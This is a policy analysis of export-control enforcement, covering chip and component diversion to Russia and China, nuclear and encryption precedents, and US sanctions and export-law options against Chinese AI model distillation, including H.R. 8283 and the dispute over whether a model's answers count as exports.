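The most critical evidence comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, American companies made about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong, and BIS selected 642 for a check after delivery, about one in 14,600. It never carried out 23 of those checks and left another 76 unresolved for months or years. Because of the delays, BIS did not add the Chinese parties to the watch list in 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, and its managers learned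 of these problems from the auditors.

BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the May audit, and it has a point, because most American exports fall outside its authority or are harmless. Comparing checks with licences might be fairer. In fiscal 2023, BIS made about one check after delivery for every 22 licences it approved worldwide, though one licence can cover many shipments and some checks concern goods that needed no licence. At that rate, an honest but careless buyer has some reason to expect a visit. The missed follow-up is harder to excuse, since BIS had already done most of the work of finding those buyers.

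### Western components in Russian weapons

The United States and its allies imposed sweeping export controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and by 2023 the coalition had 39 members. In August 2022 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them made by American companies, in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. Many of the components were microchips of the kind found in household appliances.

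Russia had presumably bought many of those parts before the invasion, so finding them doesn't show that the new controls failed. But investigators kept finding Western parts in newly built weapons. The parts are cheap, manufacturers sell millions of them through distributors, and a trader in a third country can pass them on with little risk. They usually reached Russia through companies in places that had not joined the controls or did little to enforce them.

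After Ukraine recovered American-branded parts from Iranian drones, BIS began to identify many low-technology goods by their customs codes instead of their technical features, which lets officials in any country track them in ordinary trade statistics. In July 2023 the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain agreed on a list of 38 high-priority items, and had extended it to 50 by February 2024. BIS also started listing addresses, including 16 in Hong Kong and Turkey tied to shell companies that had allegedly diverted $130 million in goods (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). A shell company can easily change its name, but a new one at a listed address still attracts attention, much as a shared payment card links a distiller's new account to an old one.

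BIS made 676 end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023.

| Result | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

BIS cites the 20 percent of checks that were not favourable as evidence that its checks work. Those checks did find suspicious buyers, but in most of them officials failed to establish what had happened to the goods. The specialists who chose the checks searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, a task a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Seven of the 38 unfavourable results led to no investigation. BIS never put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on its watch list and took 706 days to add another.

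Prosecution has also been slow. BIS opened 290 cases connected with Russia or Belarus during the audited period and had closed only seven. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, a case generally takes four to five years, which is longer than the war had lasted when the auditors began work.

The controls still imposed costs. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods needed for the battlefield were about 10 percent lower by value in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion. If prices rose, the quantity fell by more than that, which weakens critics' reading of the figure as evidence of failure. A 50 percent price rise, for example, would mean that Russia received 40 percent fewer goods (0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6). Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that Chinese exporters raised prices for controlled goods by an average of 87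 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers.

The controls mainly raised prices for Russia and caused delays while its buyers found new suppliers, but Russia still got the parts it needed to keep making missiles and drones. A state at war will pay nearly twice the price for a chip that accounts for a tiny part of a missile's cost.

### AI chips in China

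Advanced AI chips should be much easier to control. Nvidia designs most of them, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of those. The chips are expensive and usually ship in servers that weigh over 100 kilograms and carry serial numbers. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell the most powerful ones to China, and it has since changed the limits several times. In 2025 it restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy and began considering licences for some advanced chips case by case.

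Smugglers have nevertheless moved large numbers of AI chips into China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with 140,000 as its central estimate. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods directly.

Prosecutions suggest that the total is above the bottom of the range. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, that would be about 67,000 chips. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. The charges against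 the other two have not been proven. In a separate case, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner accused of helping to smuggle over $300 million of servers.

Smuggled chips seem to have reached serious AI developers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026) cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time.

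Some routes may not require smuggling. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A sale inside the United States isn't an export, so the usual licence check comes only if the chips leave the country. Renting is harder still to control, because someone in China can use the chips over the internet while they stay at their licensed location, where an inspector counting the servers would find none missing.

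There is decent evidence that the chip controls hurt China, despite smuggling. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. BIS says that China's main chip manufacturers scaled back their plans after the October 2022 rules, though it is hardly a neutral judge of its own policy. China's large deficit in computing power, described earlier, also fits a real shortage, although heavy American investment explains part of the gap. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants more money for enforcement, says the controls have hampered China's access to AI hardware, but also that smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of chips.

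Both claims can be true. A laboratory that can get 20,000 smuggled chips can train a good model, but it can't easily build a data centre with a million of them, and it pays extra for hardware without the manufacturer's support. The controls have probably denied China computing power in bulk and made what it can still get slower and more expensive to obtain. They have not kept any determined Chinese laboratory from training competitive models. If distillation makes up for missing computing power, they may also have given those laboratories another reason to copy American models.

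Prosecutors have also achieved more in the chip cases than in the Russian ones. The companies that sell servers are large, have offices in the United States and keep records, so a court can reach them. BIS fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, $252 million in February 2026 for supplying a firm on the Entity List. A fine that large gives other American suppliers a strong reason to ask their customers more questions, but it does much less to deter a trading company in a third country that can close and reopen under another name. Investigators also have more leads than they can handle, according to Torres Trade Law's summary of testimony by the head of BIS.

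### What success depended on

The number of suppliers probably matters most for enforcement. Officials can ask Nvidia, a few server makers and their main distributors to check customers, and can punish companies that don't. Nobody can do the same for every distributor of a two-dollar microchip. Having few suppliers helps only while buyers lack a good substitute, and China is working hard to produce one.

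End-use controls also depend on whether inspectors can count the goods. An officer can check the serial numbers in a server hall against those on a licence, and a missing server is evidence of diversion even if nobody knows where it went. Missing microchips don't show diversion in the same way, because a factory can claim to have used them up. Counting can confirm where a server is, but not what someone is computing on it.

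The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs the cooperation of a buyer's government to carry out inspections. China had often delayed visits, leaving a backlog of checks. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would put companies on the Unverified List, and then on the Entity List, if their government kept preventing checks. Companies on the Entity List can lose access to American goods. According to BIS, this policy eliminated the backlog. The threat worked because the companies wanted to keep buying, so it would have had little effect on a firm that already had everything it needed.

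Cooperation among exporting countries keeps a buyer from turning to other sellers, which is why the shared list of high-priority goods mattered in the Russian case. Cooperation from transit countries matters just as much but is harder to get, because their traders profit from the trade and their governments may not see the buyer as an enemy. Most of the known diversion in both cases went through transit countries.

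Finally, officials have to act on what they find. The inspector general's audits describe suspicious buyers that BIS had identified but left off its watch lists. More staff and better software would probably fix this, whereas a treaty or new technology would not. They are also cheap compared with the goods at stake. The entire BIS budget for 2026 was less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

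## When a controlled good could be copied or its product reused

An inspector who counts the servers in a data centre is checking the same objects that the exporter shipped. Exports are harder to track when they can be copied or used to make something else. A reactor turns uranium into plutonium, and an engineer can build a machine from a set of drawings. To limit such uses, the supplier has to attach a condition to something it never sold, as a developer does when it tries to control a student model. Governments faced this problem with a Canadian reactor in India, Dutch centrifuge designs in Pakistan and American encryption software that anyone could download.

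### The Canadian reactor in India

In April 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with the CIRUS research reactor as development aid. According to the archive summary *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), the agreement limited the reactor to peaceful purposes. The United States obtained a similar promise for the heavy water the reactor needed.

CIRUS also made plutonium, which stays in the used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. According to *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar 2022), a history of India's nuclear programme, India contracted an American company, Vitro International, for the designs of such a plant in 1959. Vitro could sell them because the United States had relaxed its secrecy rules five years earlier. Indian engineers then built the plant themselves, so no safeguards applied to it.

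The suppliers and India disagreed about the word "peaceful" long before the test. In *Memorandum from Ray Cline, Director, Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, Cline (1972) told the head of the CIA that neither agreement provided for inspections to see how India used the plutonium or expressly ruled out a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, such as one for digging a canal. India had rejected the American and Canadian view that any nuclear explosion amounts to a weapons test. By then it probably had 50 to 60 kilograms of plutonium from CIRUS.

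The United States had put its view in writing in 1970, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned India directly. But a warning years after delivery couldn't add a term to the agreement. India's reading also had some support at the time, because the United States had its own programme for developing nuclear explosives for construction work.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground, and the suppliers learned of it from India. According to the State Department's *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, India's foreign secretary told the American chargé d'affaires two hours after the explosion that his country had carried out a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

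The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes an earlier sign, a "blackout" of India's plutonium statistics that began around 1970. After the test, Canadian officials who had inspected Indian sites could give the American embassy only a rough estimate of the stock, between 50 and 100 kilograms, according to a cable from the State Department (1974). Without knowing how much plutonium existed, a supplier would have struggled to notice if some was missing.

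Carnegie Endowment (2006) concludes that India "cheated on its commitments" and notes that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. That admission badly undermines India's claim to have kept its promise. But Cline's memo shows that the suppliers knew of the gap in the wording two years before the test and hadn't persuaded India to close it.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation immediately and ended it in May 1976. The two governments gave different accounts of the final talks. According to openparliament.ca, a Canadian minister later told Parliament that India had declined tougher safeguards. Sarkar quotes India's foreign secretary as saying that India was willing to accept stronger safeguards on the power station Canada was helping it build in Rajasthan, and that Canada broke off the talks when they were almost complete. Either way, Canada could withhold future supplies but could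 not recover the plutonium, and CIRUS kept running until 2010.

India also found another supplier, signing a contract in June 1976 for 200 tons of Soviet heavy water. The Soviet Union insisted on inspections and on a promise that India would not use material produced with the heavy water for weapons or "any other nuclear explosive mechanism". India therefore got around Canada's sanction, but it had to accept wording that Canada's 1956 agreement had lacked.

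India had meanwhile copied a Canadian reactor design. The two Canadian-type reactors in Rajasthan were open to inspection, but India was building two more at Kalpakkam without foreign help or safeguards. A promise about CIRUS, however well worded, would not have covered the Kalpakkam reactors. Cline estimated that the pair could make 320 kilograms of plutonium a year, compared with perhaps 70 kilograms from CIRUS in its first nine years, although he doubted that India would run them that way.

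### What the Nuclear Suppliers Group could agree on

The test led seven countries, including the Soviet Union, to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the negotiations. Members agreed to ask buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives of any kind. They also drew up a "trigger list" of goods they would export only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could apply safeguards.

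Canada and France disagreed over how far the safeguards should extend. Canada wanted a buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, an arrangement known as full-scope safeguards. France refused and instead proposed the "contamination principle", under which safeguards would cover any material produced in an exported facility. The French argued that this would achieve nearly the same result.

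Kalpakkam is a good reason to doubt that. The contamination principle does not apply to a reactor built from domestic parts and run on local uranium, because nothing in it is imported. George Vest, the American official who handled the talks, acknowledged that the guidelines would not prevent "indigenous" development. The United States accepted the weaker rule because it needed France in the group.

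The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted full-scope safeguards only after the 1990–91 Gulf crisis, when investigators discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. It later granted India an exception. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each government decides how to apply them.

### Khan's centrifuge designs

India's test gave Pakistan another reason to seek a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was then working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. Urenco used gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter and heavier atoms. A plant with thousands of them can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. Khan helped translate secret design documents in 1974. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of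 the companies that supplied the parts.

Only secrecy protected the designs. The three governments had agreed by treaty to guard the technology, and Khan's employer had to keep its classified work confidential. Pakistan had promised nothing and bought nothing from Urenco, so the Netherlands had no agreement under which to demand inspections and could take legal action only against Khan. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain further secrets from former colleagues, but an appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

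Pakistan's purchases exposed the programme in 1978 and 1979, when British officials discovered that Khan's network was trying to buy inverters, which control the electricity supply to a centrifuge's motor. Factories use inverters for many ordinary purposes, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had left such dual-use goods off its first list. Britain tightened its controls, but Pakistan had already received some of the equipment.

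From then on, governments had little control over the drawings but could still do a good deal to restrict the materials and equipment needed to build centrifuges. Centrifuge rotors need unusually strong materials and precise machining, and a useful plant needs thousands of rotors. An American steelmaker reported a suspicious order for a special steel in 1987, and a court convicted the buyer, who had been acting for Pakistan. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to control a long list of dual-use goods. These measures came too late to stop Pakistan, which was producing weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

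Khan's network also sold what he had copied to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and these sales show more clearly that designs are of little use without the parts. Iran got its first designs and sample components in 1987 but announced only in 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power stations. Libya ordered thousands of advanced centrifuges, but inspectors later found many casings and hardly any rotors. Export controls were not the only cause of either delay, since Libya had little industry of its own and Iran had other technical problems. But both countries had to keep ordering from abroad, and every order gave investigators another chance to discover their programmes.

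In October 2003, American, British, German and Italian authorities had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy on its way to Libya with centrifuge parts that a Malaysian factory had made for the network. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, after negotiations that had begun before the seizure, and handed over documents that exposed the suppliers. In Iran, inspectors recognised the machines as an early Urenco design and found traces of highly enriched uranium. Comparison with parts from Pakistan indicated that most of the traces had arrived on imported components. The inspectors could trace the copies because they had physical access to the machines and to similar parts from the source.

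Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. In April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control exports of goods related to weapons of mass destruction. That mattered because the network had used factories and ports in countries with weak controls. But the resolution couldn't bring back designs that had already been shared. The Swiss government had investigators destroy files belonging to one family of suppliers, but nobody could be sure there were no other copies.

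### Encryption software

Encryption software scrambles text so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the United States classed most strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. The government feared that foreign armies, spies and criminals would use it to hide their messages from US intelligence agencies.

The strength of a well-designed system depends largely on the length of its key. A key of *n* binary digits, or bits, has

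$$2^n$$

possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Companies could generally export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 computers to find such a key in three and a half hours. At the same rate, trying enough 56-bit keys would have taken about 26 years, because there are 65,536 times as many. A purpose-built machine nevertheless found a 56-bit key in under three days in 1998.

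Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) and released it in June 1991, making much stronger encryption freely available. Other people posted it online, and it was soon used abroad by people who had made no promise to Zimmermann or the US government. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began distributing PGP in 1994, it asked people to confirm that they were in the United States or Canada, but copies continued to spread.

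Anyone could see PGP on foreign computers, so the breach was easy to detect. Deciding whom to punish was harder. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, and even a conviction would not have removed PGP from the foreign computers that already had it.

The rules also treated paper and discs differently. In 1994 the State Department decided that Phil Karn, an engineer, could export a book containing encryption source code (the text programmers write to create software) but not a disc containing the same code. Supporters of PGP published its code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The government was controlling the medium more than the information, and a patient reader could turn the printed code back into software.

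Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the licensing rules in 1995 because he wanted to publish his encryption method as an academic paper and as source code. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and an appeals panel decided by two votes to one in May 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on that speech. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not promptly get a court to review a refusal.

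That ruling was less decisive than its reputation. The appeals court withdrew it a few months later so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The courts therefore never decided whether a better-designed licensing system would have been lawful.

Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in a June 1999 survey. American companies could argue that the controls cost them sales without denying foreigners strong encryption. Large companies still obeyed the controls because they wanted to keep selling, and they shipped versions of popular browsers with weak encryption to customers abroad. But the controls did not stop a volunteer who gave the software away.

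Many websites kept supporting the old, weak export-grade encryption for compatibility. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using it.

The government announced the relaxation in September 1999 and published new rules in January 2000. Companies could export products with keys of any length to most private customers after a one-time technical review. People could post freely available source code online if they told the government where to find it. The rules still restricted sales to embargoed countries, some products for foreign governments and knowingly helping certain forbidden users. In 2021 the government stopped requiring this notice for most freely available code that uses standard encryption methods. The United States still controls encryption, but the controls mainly govern identifiable exporters and their customers and have little effect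 on code that is already public.

### Following the material and the copied plant

The simplest way to control a product is to name it in the original condition. Canada had begun to do this before India's test. Its agreement with India and the IAEA, which the agency's board approved in 1971, covered nuclear material "used or produced" in the Rajasthan power station. The agreement therefore applied to any plutonium the station made from uranium.

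Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme until 1966, had warned when countries were drafting the IAEA's rules that this approach would create an "infinite chain of control". Plutonium from one reactor can fuel a second, which makes more plutonium for a third, so a country that accepted help once might face inspections indefinitely. He also thought it unfair that the controls would apply only to countries that needed the agency's help. His complaint was reasonable, but the long chain also makes the rule useful, because a condition that ended with the first reactor would leave the plutonium uncontrolled.

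Inspectors can follow the chain because plutonium is scarce, detectable and measurable. They compare what a reactor should have made with what the operator can show them:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{received or produced} - \text{removed} - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kilograms of nuclear material, makes 10 and ships 5. It should have 45 left. If inspectors find 42, the operator has to explain the other 3. Measurement errors and waste complicate the real calculation, and a large plant can lose track of several kilograms without anyone stealing them. Still, taking material for a bomb reduces the plant's stock, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

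Suppliers also tried to extend safeguards to copied plants. Guidelines that the IAEA published for them in 1978 did this for the most sensitive kinds, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants. A buyer had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built within an agreed period. The supplier did not have to prove that the buyer had copied its design, so a buyer that developed its own version would face inspections too. The condition applied only to buyers, so it would not have covered designs that Khan had taken.

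### Controlling knowledge before it spreads

Export law also covers technical data, such as drawings, specifications and manufacturing instructions. An American company may need a licence to email a controlled drawing abroad, just as it would to ship the machine. Under the "deemed export" rule, it may also need one to show the drawing to a foreign employee in the United States. Khan's access in the Netherlands is the kind of disclosure this rule is meant to cover, although a licence would not have stopped someone who was trusted and later broke that trust.

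Recipients of some controlled technology must first promise the exporter in writing not to pass the information, or certain products made from it, to specified countries. However, American export rules generally exclude published information. A licence requirement for a design that anyone can read in a library would mostly burden honest engineers.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control some goods made abroad. A Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to sell a chip to certain customers even if the chip contains no American parts. The rule can apply if the chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the factory made it with equipment that is such a product.

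The direct product rule goes further than the older rule on American content, which generally applies when controlled American parts exceed a set share of a foreign product's value, often 25 percent. A $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled American parts would fall below that threshold. The direct product rule doesn't depend on value, so it could cover a chip with no American parts.

The United States greatly expanded the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Taiwan's TSMC, which made Huawei's most advanced chips, then stopped taking Huawei's orders. The rule reached these foreign-made chips because TSMC relied on American equipment and software and could not do without its American suppliers. Huawei's consumer revenue fell by about half in 2021, though part of the fall came from its sale of a phone brand. By 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

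### An item, its product and the knowledge to make it

A supplier has the most control over an item before delivering it. After that, its control depends on the buyer needing fuel, parts or repairs. Control over what the item produces can last longer if the original condition names that product and inspectors can count it. The supply terms for the CIRUS reactor included neither explicit wording nor inspections. A supplier's main chance to control knowledge is before it spreads, because someone can copy a design without touching the original and may have no obligations to the supplier.

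Whether governments can still control a good after it has been copied depends on what else the copier needs. Khan's customers had the designs but still needed thousands of precise parts, which governments could seize, while a PGP user needed only a computer. Student models fall at different points between the two. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so a government may still be able to make the model harder to run even if it can't recall the weights. A small student model that runs on a laptop is much closer to PGP.

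## Using sanctions and export law against distillers

A developer can close a distiller's account and perhaps sue it, but only a government can stop other companies from doing business with it. The US Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to send it American goods. The Treasury can freeze its property and forbid Americans to pay it. Agencies can refuse to use its products, regulators can make resellers and cloud companies check their customers, and prosecutors can bring charges. None of these powers depends on a contract, so a government can use them against a company that never accepted OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms.

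In September 2026 US agencies named six Chinese companies they accused of distillation. As far as is publicly known, the government had not punished any of them for it by early December.

### The Entity List so far

No company appears to be on the Entity List because of distillation. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found no such listing as of October. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still calling for one in a student journal article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

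The House Homeland Security Committee points out that Zhipu is on the Entity List, but Commerce added it in January 2025 for supporting China's military modernisation, more than a year before Anthropic accused it of distillation. DeepSeek was nearly added too, also over military and intelligence work. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that the White House had held back to avoid raising tensions with China.

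Zhipu's record suggests that putting a company on the Entity List may achieve little. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 while on the list and, if Anthropic is right, kept querying American models. Commerce already required a licence to sell the most powerful chips to any Chinese laboratory, so the listing cut off less than it would for a company that could still buy freely. The list restricts access to goods, software and technology, and a chatbot's answer probably does not count as any of these.

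### The White House memorandum and the October bill

The White House set out its policy on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, signed by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to share what it knows about distillation campaigns with American AI companies, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

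The last commitment is vague, and the memorandum penalises nobody. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, asks the White House to name the legal powers it intends to use. It suggests the Entity List and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions for serious trade-secret theft. Using the 2022 act would depend on the trade-secret argument described earlier, which no court has accepted. The select committee on China wants the government to treat model extraction as industrial espionage, but prosecutors who charged a distiller with stealing trade secrets would face the same difficulty. They might do better with charges based on false identities and payments, but they would still need a defendant they could arrest.

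The commitment on coordination could do more in the short run. Bloomberg reported in April that developers were sharing little information about distillation because they weren't sure what competition law allowed. An article in Just Security recommends a joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like one they issued in 2014 to reassure companies sharing cybersecurity information. Its author works for an organisation that has formally asked for this statement. The statement would cost the government very little and wouldn't require it to accuse anyone.

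In October a bipartisan group in Congress proposed that NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that the bill would also bring companies together to work on cyber defence. A sponsor complained that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Guidance might help a small developer that has no security team, but it doesn't reduce what distillers gain by stealing.

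### H.R. 8283

The main proposal for penalties is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended it and approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site The Lobby. The page listed votes in the full House and Senate as still to come. Supporters had hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. It doesn't seem to have become law by December, since Hansen was urging its passage in mid-November.

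The details below come from the bill as introduced, so the committee's amendments may have changed some of them. The bill defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the querying meets any one of three conditions:

1. It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
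3. It breaks a term that specifically forbids using outputs to train or improve another model.

The third condition would turn a private contract term into a basis for federal sanctions. A developer wouldn't have to prove its losses or overcome the copyright arguments that make a lawsuit uncertain. The government also wouldn't have to show that the student model improved. It could infer the distiller's purpose from the volume and timing of queries, the use of coordinated accounts, a focus on particular skills, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar evidence in its February accusations.

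If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the foreign companies that sell them accounts. It would publish the attackers' names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The bill would then allow, but not require, the president to freeze any of their property under US jurisdiction using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions.

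The bill's Entity List provision would require officials to vote within 210 days on whether to list companies identified as having carried out or assisted attacks, but only for attacks that occurred after the State Department finished its assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the required vote would cover attacks from only the following 30. Commerce could still list a company for earlier attacks, as it can today, but the bill wouldn't require a vote on whether to do so.

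The definition also has a gap, because it covers querying and may not reach a laboratory that trains on a dataset somebody else collected. Anthropic says SenseTime bought exchanges from resellers. The government could pursue the foreign resellers, and perhaps SenseTime if it had directed them, but a company that only bought a dataset would have a good defence.

### Whether an answer is an export

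The government could require a licence before foreigners use a model, instead of punishing distillers afterwards. The Commerce Department tried this on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic removed both models for everyone. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

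The order relied on the idea that using a hosted model involves an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that is doubtful. The export rules treat the *release* of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department's export office stated in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The office has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

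Commerce's best reply is probably that selling answers might amount to handing over the technology, if enough answers let a foreign laboratory reproduce the model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is imperfect, because a distiller doesn't recover the teacher's weights even after millions of queries. But this difference hardly helps Commerce, because if the controlled technology is the weights, the distiller never receives it.

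A second theory treats each answer as technology, which the rules define to include information "necessary" for developing or using a controlled item. According to Lawfare, this arguably covers some outputs, such as those that would enable a cyberattack, but it is "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The theory seems sound for an answer containing controlled missile data but is much weaker for the programming exercises and general reasoning that distillers mostly collect, since little of that is necessary for any particular controlled item.

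Sanctions law covers services more readily than export law does. The Treasury already forbids Americans to provide certain cloud-based services to Russia. But IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. A company that sued over the June order has argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

A secure licensing system would therefore need a new statute. Congress could give Commerce power over remote access to models, specifying which models and customers that power covers and whether it extends to a model's ordinary answers. The select committee on China has backed a similar step for hardware, the Remote Access Security Act. H.R. 8283 instead penalises the distiller's conduct, so it requires no finding that anyone exported anything. It also places much less of a burden on honest foreign customers, who lost access to Fable in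 June along with everyone else.

### What each measure can reach

| Measure | Distiller | Later user who already has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Makes American hardware and software harder to buy | No direct effect |
| Freeze on property and payments | Cuts off American customers, banks and suppliers | Little effect if the user pays the distiller nothing |
| Ban on renting advanced chips | Makes it harder to train and run models | Affects only users who are restricted themselves |
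| Procurement ban | Loses government business | Binds agencies, and contractors if it covers them |
| Limit on hosting | Loses a way to reach customers | Raises costs for users without their own servers |

The newest measure against distillers is the ban on renting chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies and other restricted entities from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting such chips abroad. The rule applies whether or not a laboratory distils, so it gives laboratories no reason to stop distilling. It could still limit distillation, because a laboratory needs computing power to train a student model on the answers it has collected.

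A freeze would hurt some distillers far more than others. Alibaba sells to merchants and cloud customers around the world, and its shares trade in New York. A small lab that gives its models away and sells mainly in China has much less to lose. The measure is therefore most powerful against Alibaba, but using it there would also cost American investors and businesses the most.

Later users are much harder to reach. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how American companies use Chinese models, based on the November report from the two House committees. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so a ban on payments would leave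 their existing models running. Nobody has shown that the models they use learned from American ones.

A procurement ban restricts users directly. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The House committees also want to stop federal contractors from using Chinese models in government work and to bar the models from the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. Many companies could comply fairly easily. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

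The buyer first has to know which model is inside a product. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and this became public only when an independent developer worked it out. The committees therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. This would help honest contractors check their suppliers, but a supplier could hide a model by leaving it off the list, and the tests for copying described earlier aren't yet reliable enough to catch this routinely.

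These bans also depend on a model's nationality, so they would exclude a Chinese model whose maker distilled nothing. Depending on the wording, they might allow an American model, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling, that was distilled from Chinese ones, even if some of its abilities originally came from Claude.

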